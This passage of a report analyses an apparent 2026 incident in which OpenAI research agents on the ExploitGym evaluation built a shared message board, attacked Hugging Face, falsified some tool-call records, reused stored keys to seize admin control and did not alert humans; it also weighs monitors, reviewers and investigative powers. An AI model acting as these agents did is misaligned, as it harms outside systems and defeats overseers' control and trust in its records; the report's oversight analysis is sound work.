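Responders linked the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its records. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and removed Artifactory from the agents' environment.

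OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every run that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI evidently did not have a complete list of where the copies were, which it needed to stop them all.

These last steps contained the agents inside OpenAI, but they came a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems. No response at any stage trapped the error.

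### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

These unsolved tasks were dangerous because an agent that cannot finish its task uses up its whole budget looking for alternatives, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The May notes began similarly, with training tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach.

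A task that no model has solved is not necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That share can exceed 22% because a model may find a correct answer by another route. The 93% figure also doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones, which keep agents working longer too. Rerunning the evaluation without the 198 tasks would be a more direct test, but OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident and told METR that even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use it.

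A misunderstanding about the scoring made the incident worse. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. They didn't rely on it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a second check would examine how they got each answer. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn about this second check, which OpenAI had not installed. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scoring, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work.

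### Three ways the error spread

The error spread through a tendency in shared weights, through messages between instances, and through material that outlasted the instances that made it.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning text from the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly learned to probe its environment. In one task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time that way. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original and also earned a reward.

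The review also measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly level during one training run, but the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from legitimate teamwork training, in which agents shared work through an approved tool.

The July rebuild provides separate evidence that the agents shared a tendency to write notes. The new Artifactory contained none of the old messages, so later agents could not have copied the idea from them. Yet agents had started a new board within a day of the earliest run in METR's records. About five hours later, another agent started the board that became the main one, apparently without knowing about the first.

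**Messages between instances.** METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. The agents that found it shared their discoveries quickly, and 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. The board kept growing as OpenAI launched more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July.

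The messages turned one agent's discovery into a joint attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before an agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and the share then rose above 90%. Some agents also coordinated others, and one sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It often made other agents recruiters, who persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly spent to run experiments that might ruin their own results.

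Any agent on the board could also have helped intercept the attack by refusing to help or warning a person. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One decided to carry on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

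This fits the experiments in which copies of a model checked each other poorly. The agents had the same training, and each saw hundreds of others treating the attack as normal. Some also wrote that they had no way to report what they had found. A simple reporting tool would be easy to add, but it would have helped little here if only six agents in 1,200 had thought to use it.

**Material left behind.** On 19 July, agents in a separate run found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used these to regain administrator control, which led to the takeover that finally triggered OpenAI's response. These agents ran on a different internal model from the earlier ones. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, but had different later training. The stored material allowed the error to pass from one model to another, although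 the two sets of agents were not active at the same time.

Each route needed its own fix, because retraining the research model would have left the keys in place, and new agents could have built another board even after the keys were deleted. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also decided to stop work on models derived from the research model, which may have blocked inheritance through training.

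### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the attack. It ran two preliminary tests afterwards. In one, it gave a model the system prompt and scaffold from its coding agent, Codex, instead of the simpler ones it uses for research. The model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. In the other, Codex's automatic reviewer checked records of the incident and flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

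This is good evidence that the safeguards would have helped, because a reviewer that flags most of the dangerous actions in a run has many chances to stop the run early. METR also thought OpenAI's filters for hacking requests would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this.

However, OpenAI does not report the number of runs, the exact share of actions the reviewer caught, or how often the reviewer stopped harmless ones. It also doesn't name the model used in the first test, which matters because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model. OpenAI chose the records after it knew what had gone wrong.

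Catching most serious attempts may also not be enough when agents share their results. If a reviewer stops 99% of serious attempts and 700 agents make one attempt each, about seven still succeed, and a single success shared on the message board is enough to help all the other agents. The reviewer would need to end an agent's run after the first serious flag, or alert someone who could close the board.

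An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised one on 27 June, and staff correctly identified the message board but let the run continue. More alerts of the same kind might have led to the same decision.

OpenAI also could not have left every safeguard on, because a filter that refuses hacking tasks would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test. But a reviewer that allows attacks only on the assigned target would not have interfered with the measurement, and neither would a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, though this claim also rests on hindsight.

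### Changes to OpenAI's incident response

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring of reasoning text to its training and evaluation runs for frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. For a severe alert, such as one about an agent crossing an important security boundary, OpenAI calls someone in at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

Probably the most useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

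OpenAI is also developing tools that can stop every run of a given kind, and a way to end evaluations automatically when the person on call does not answer. A new protocol will list the behaviour that staff must report, including unauthorised communication between agents, and will specify who may pause or restore a system. The protocol addresses the failure in May, when one team saw the problem but incident responders apparently did not hear of it.

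The rule's effectiveness will depend on how often the monitor raises false alarms, since each one could halt someone's research and staff might soon learn to dismiss alarms within the 30 minutes. OpenAI's report does not give the false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge whether the default will last in ordinary use.

The company has also used two layers of network control to separate high-risk agents more strictly from the internet and from each other's machines. These limits don't depend on anyone reading an alert correctly. But the designers of the old environment considered its limits adequate too, so OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new environment regularly.

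### The inquiries compared

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 25 July, Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, and to provide computing resources worth $100 million for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August.

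| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, with outside advisers including CrowdStrike | Three researchers, for six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Records | Its own systems, training runs and evaluations | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, which OpenAI supplied |
| Period | April to July 2026 | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main omissions | Detailed reasons for the staff's decisions | Training, safeguards, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems and the company's response |
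| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could remove anything not already public |

When Hugging Face investigated, it could see from its servers' records what the attacker did there, but not the instructions or reasoning behind it. These records were valuable because the agents' activity inside OpenAI had left a separate set, and the companies could match stolen credentials and server addresses across the two sets. METR relied on timelines from both companies for the technical details of the intrusion.

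METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, such as how they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. METR could not ask why on-call staff had let the June run continue or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

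OpenAI's right to remove text seems to have had a limited effect on the main findings. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of often cryptic text.

On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later calculated contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a wider selection, and on its third visit it received a set that covered just over 90% of the activity on the main board. It discovered only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

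The two reports also differ most on this point. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something it had not done. All were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. It found no agent that had erased earlier entries.

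The two statements may refer to different things. OpenAI makes its claim while discussing how models cheated in training and evaluation generally, and the logs its monitors use may not be the same as the transcripts it gave METR. Neither report resolves the difference. If an agent can alter the result that appears in its transcript, an investigator can't treat that result as proof of what the command did. Records from systems the agent didn't control, such as Hugging Face's servers, then become much more important.

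Both inquiries needed automated help. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs, far more than people could read. METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of its analysis, and they produced well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so the reviewing agents had the same weights as some of the agents they reviewed.

METR reports several errors by its AI analysts. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent submitting harmful code under an innocent label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model was being deliberately deceptive. METR checked samples by hand but had to accept much of the analysis without checking it. A model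 from another company would have been more independent, although models from different companies also share many errors.

The broad findings are still fairly reliable because they don't depend only on the AI analysts. Hugging Face's records confirm the break-in, and OpenAI's account confirms the message board and the use of stolen credentials. The estimates of the agents' motives are less reliable because METR had no time to inspect the classifications behind them closely.

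### Investigators with legal powers

The limits of METR's inquiry are a strong case for investigators who can compel evidence. METR had no mandate to examine the decisions that mattered most for interception, which OpenAI's staff made in May, June and early July. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals, and it acknowledged that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The public therefore depends on OpenAI to explain its most important mistakes.

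An investigator with legal powers could, without an invitation, interview the on-call staff, obtain their messages from 27 June and decide which records were relevant. The NTSB can demand evidence this way after a transport accident. Such an investigator could also represent the interests of outsiders, including Hugging Face and the cloud customer whose environment the agents took over.

Ordinary criminal law may not fill the gap. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that a hacking offence requires knowingly attacking a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He also called OpenAI's initial announcement more publicity than admission of fault. A company that controls both the evidence and the announcement can hardly avoid that suspicion.

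The main argument for voluntary access is that it encourages companies to disclose. If the first company to open its records is punished for it, others may keep theirs closed. OpenAI let outside researchers in eight days after its announcement, while its own investigation was still under way. It invited them back twice, answered their questions and gave them more data when they found gaps. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from giving similar access affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

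This argument is strongest for near misses, which outsiders may never hear about unless a company volunteers them. It is weaker for an attack that another company has already detected and made public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, so OpenAI had little left to keep secret except the explanation. Even in this case, legal powers could do harm if companies responded by keeping fewer logs or writing less down.

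A partial answer is to borrow from American transport law, which keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages so that people have less reason to withhold what they know. A similar arrangement for AI could require full access after serious harm to outsiders, keep the resulting report out of court, and leave near misses to voluntary inquiries like METR's. The May message board would still have been left to a voluntary inquiry, so OpenAI would have had to recognise its importance before it could invite anyone to look.
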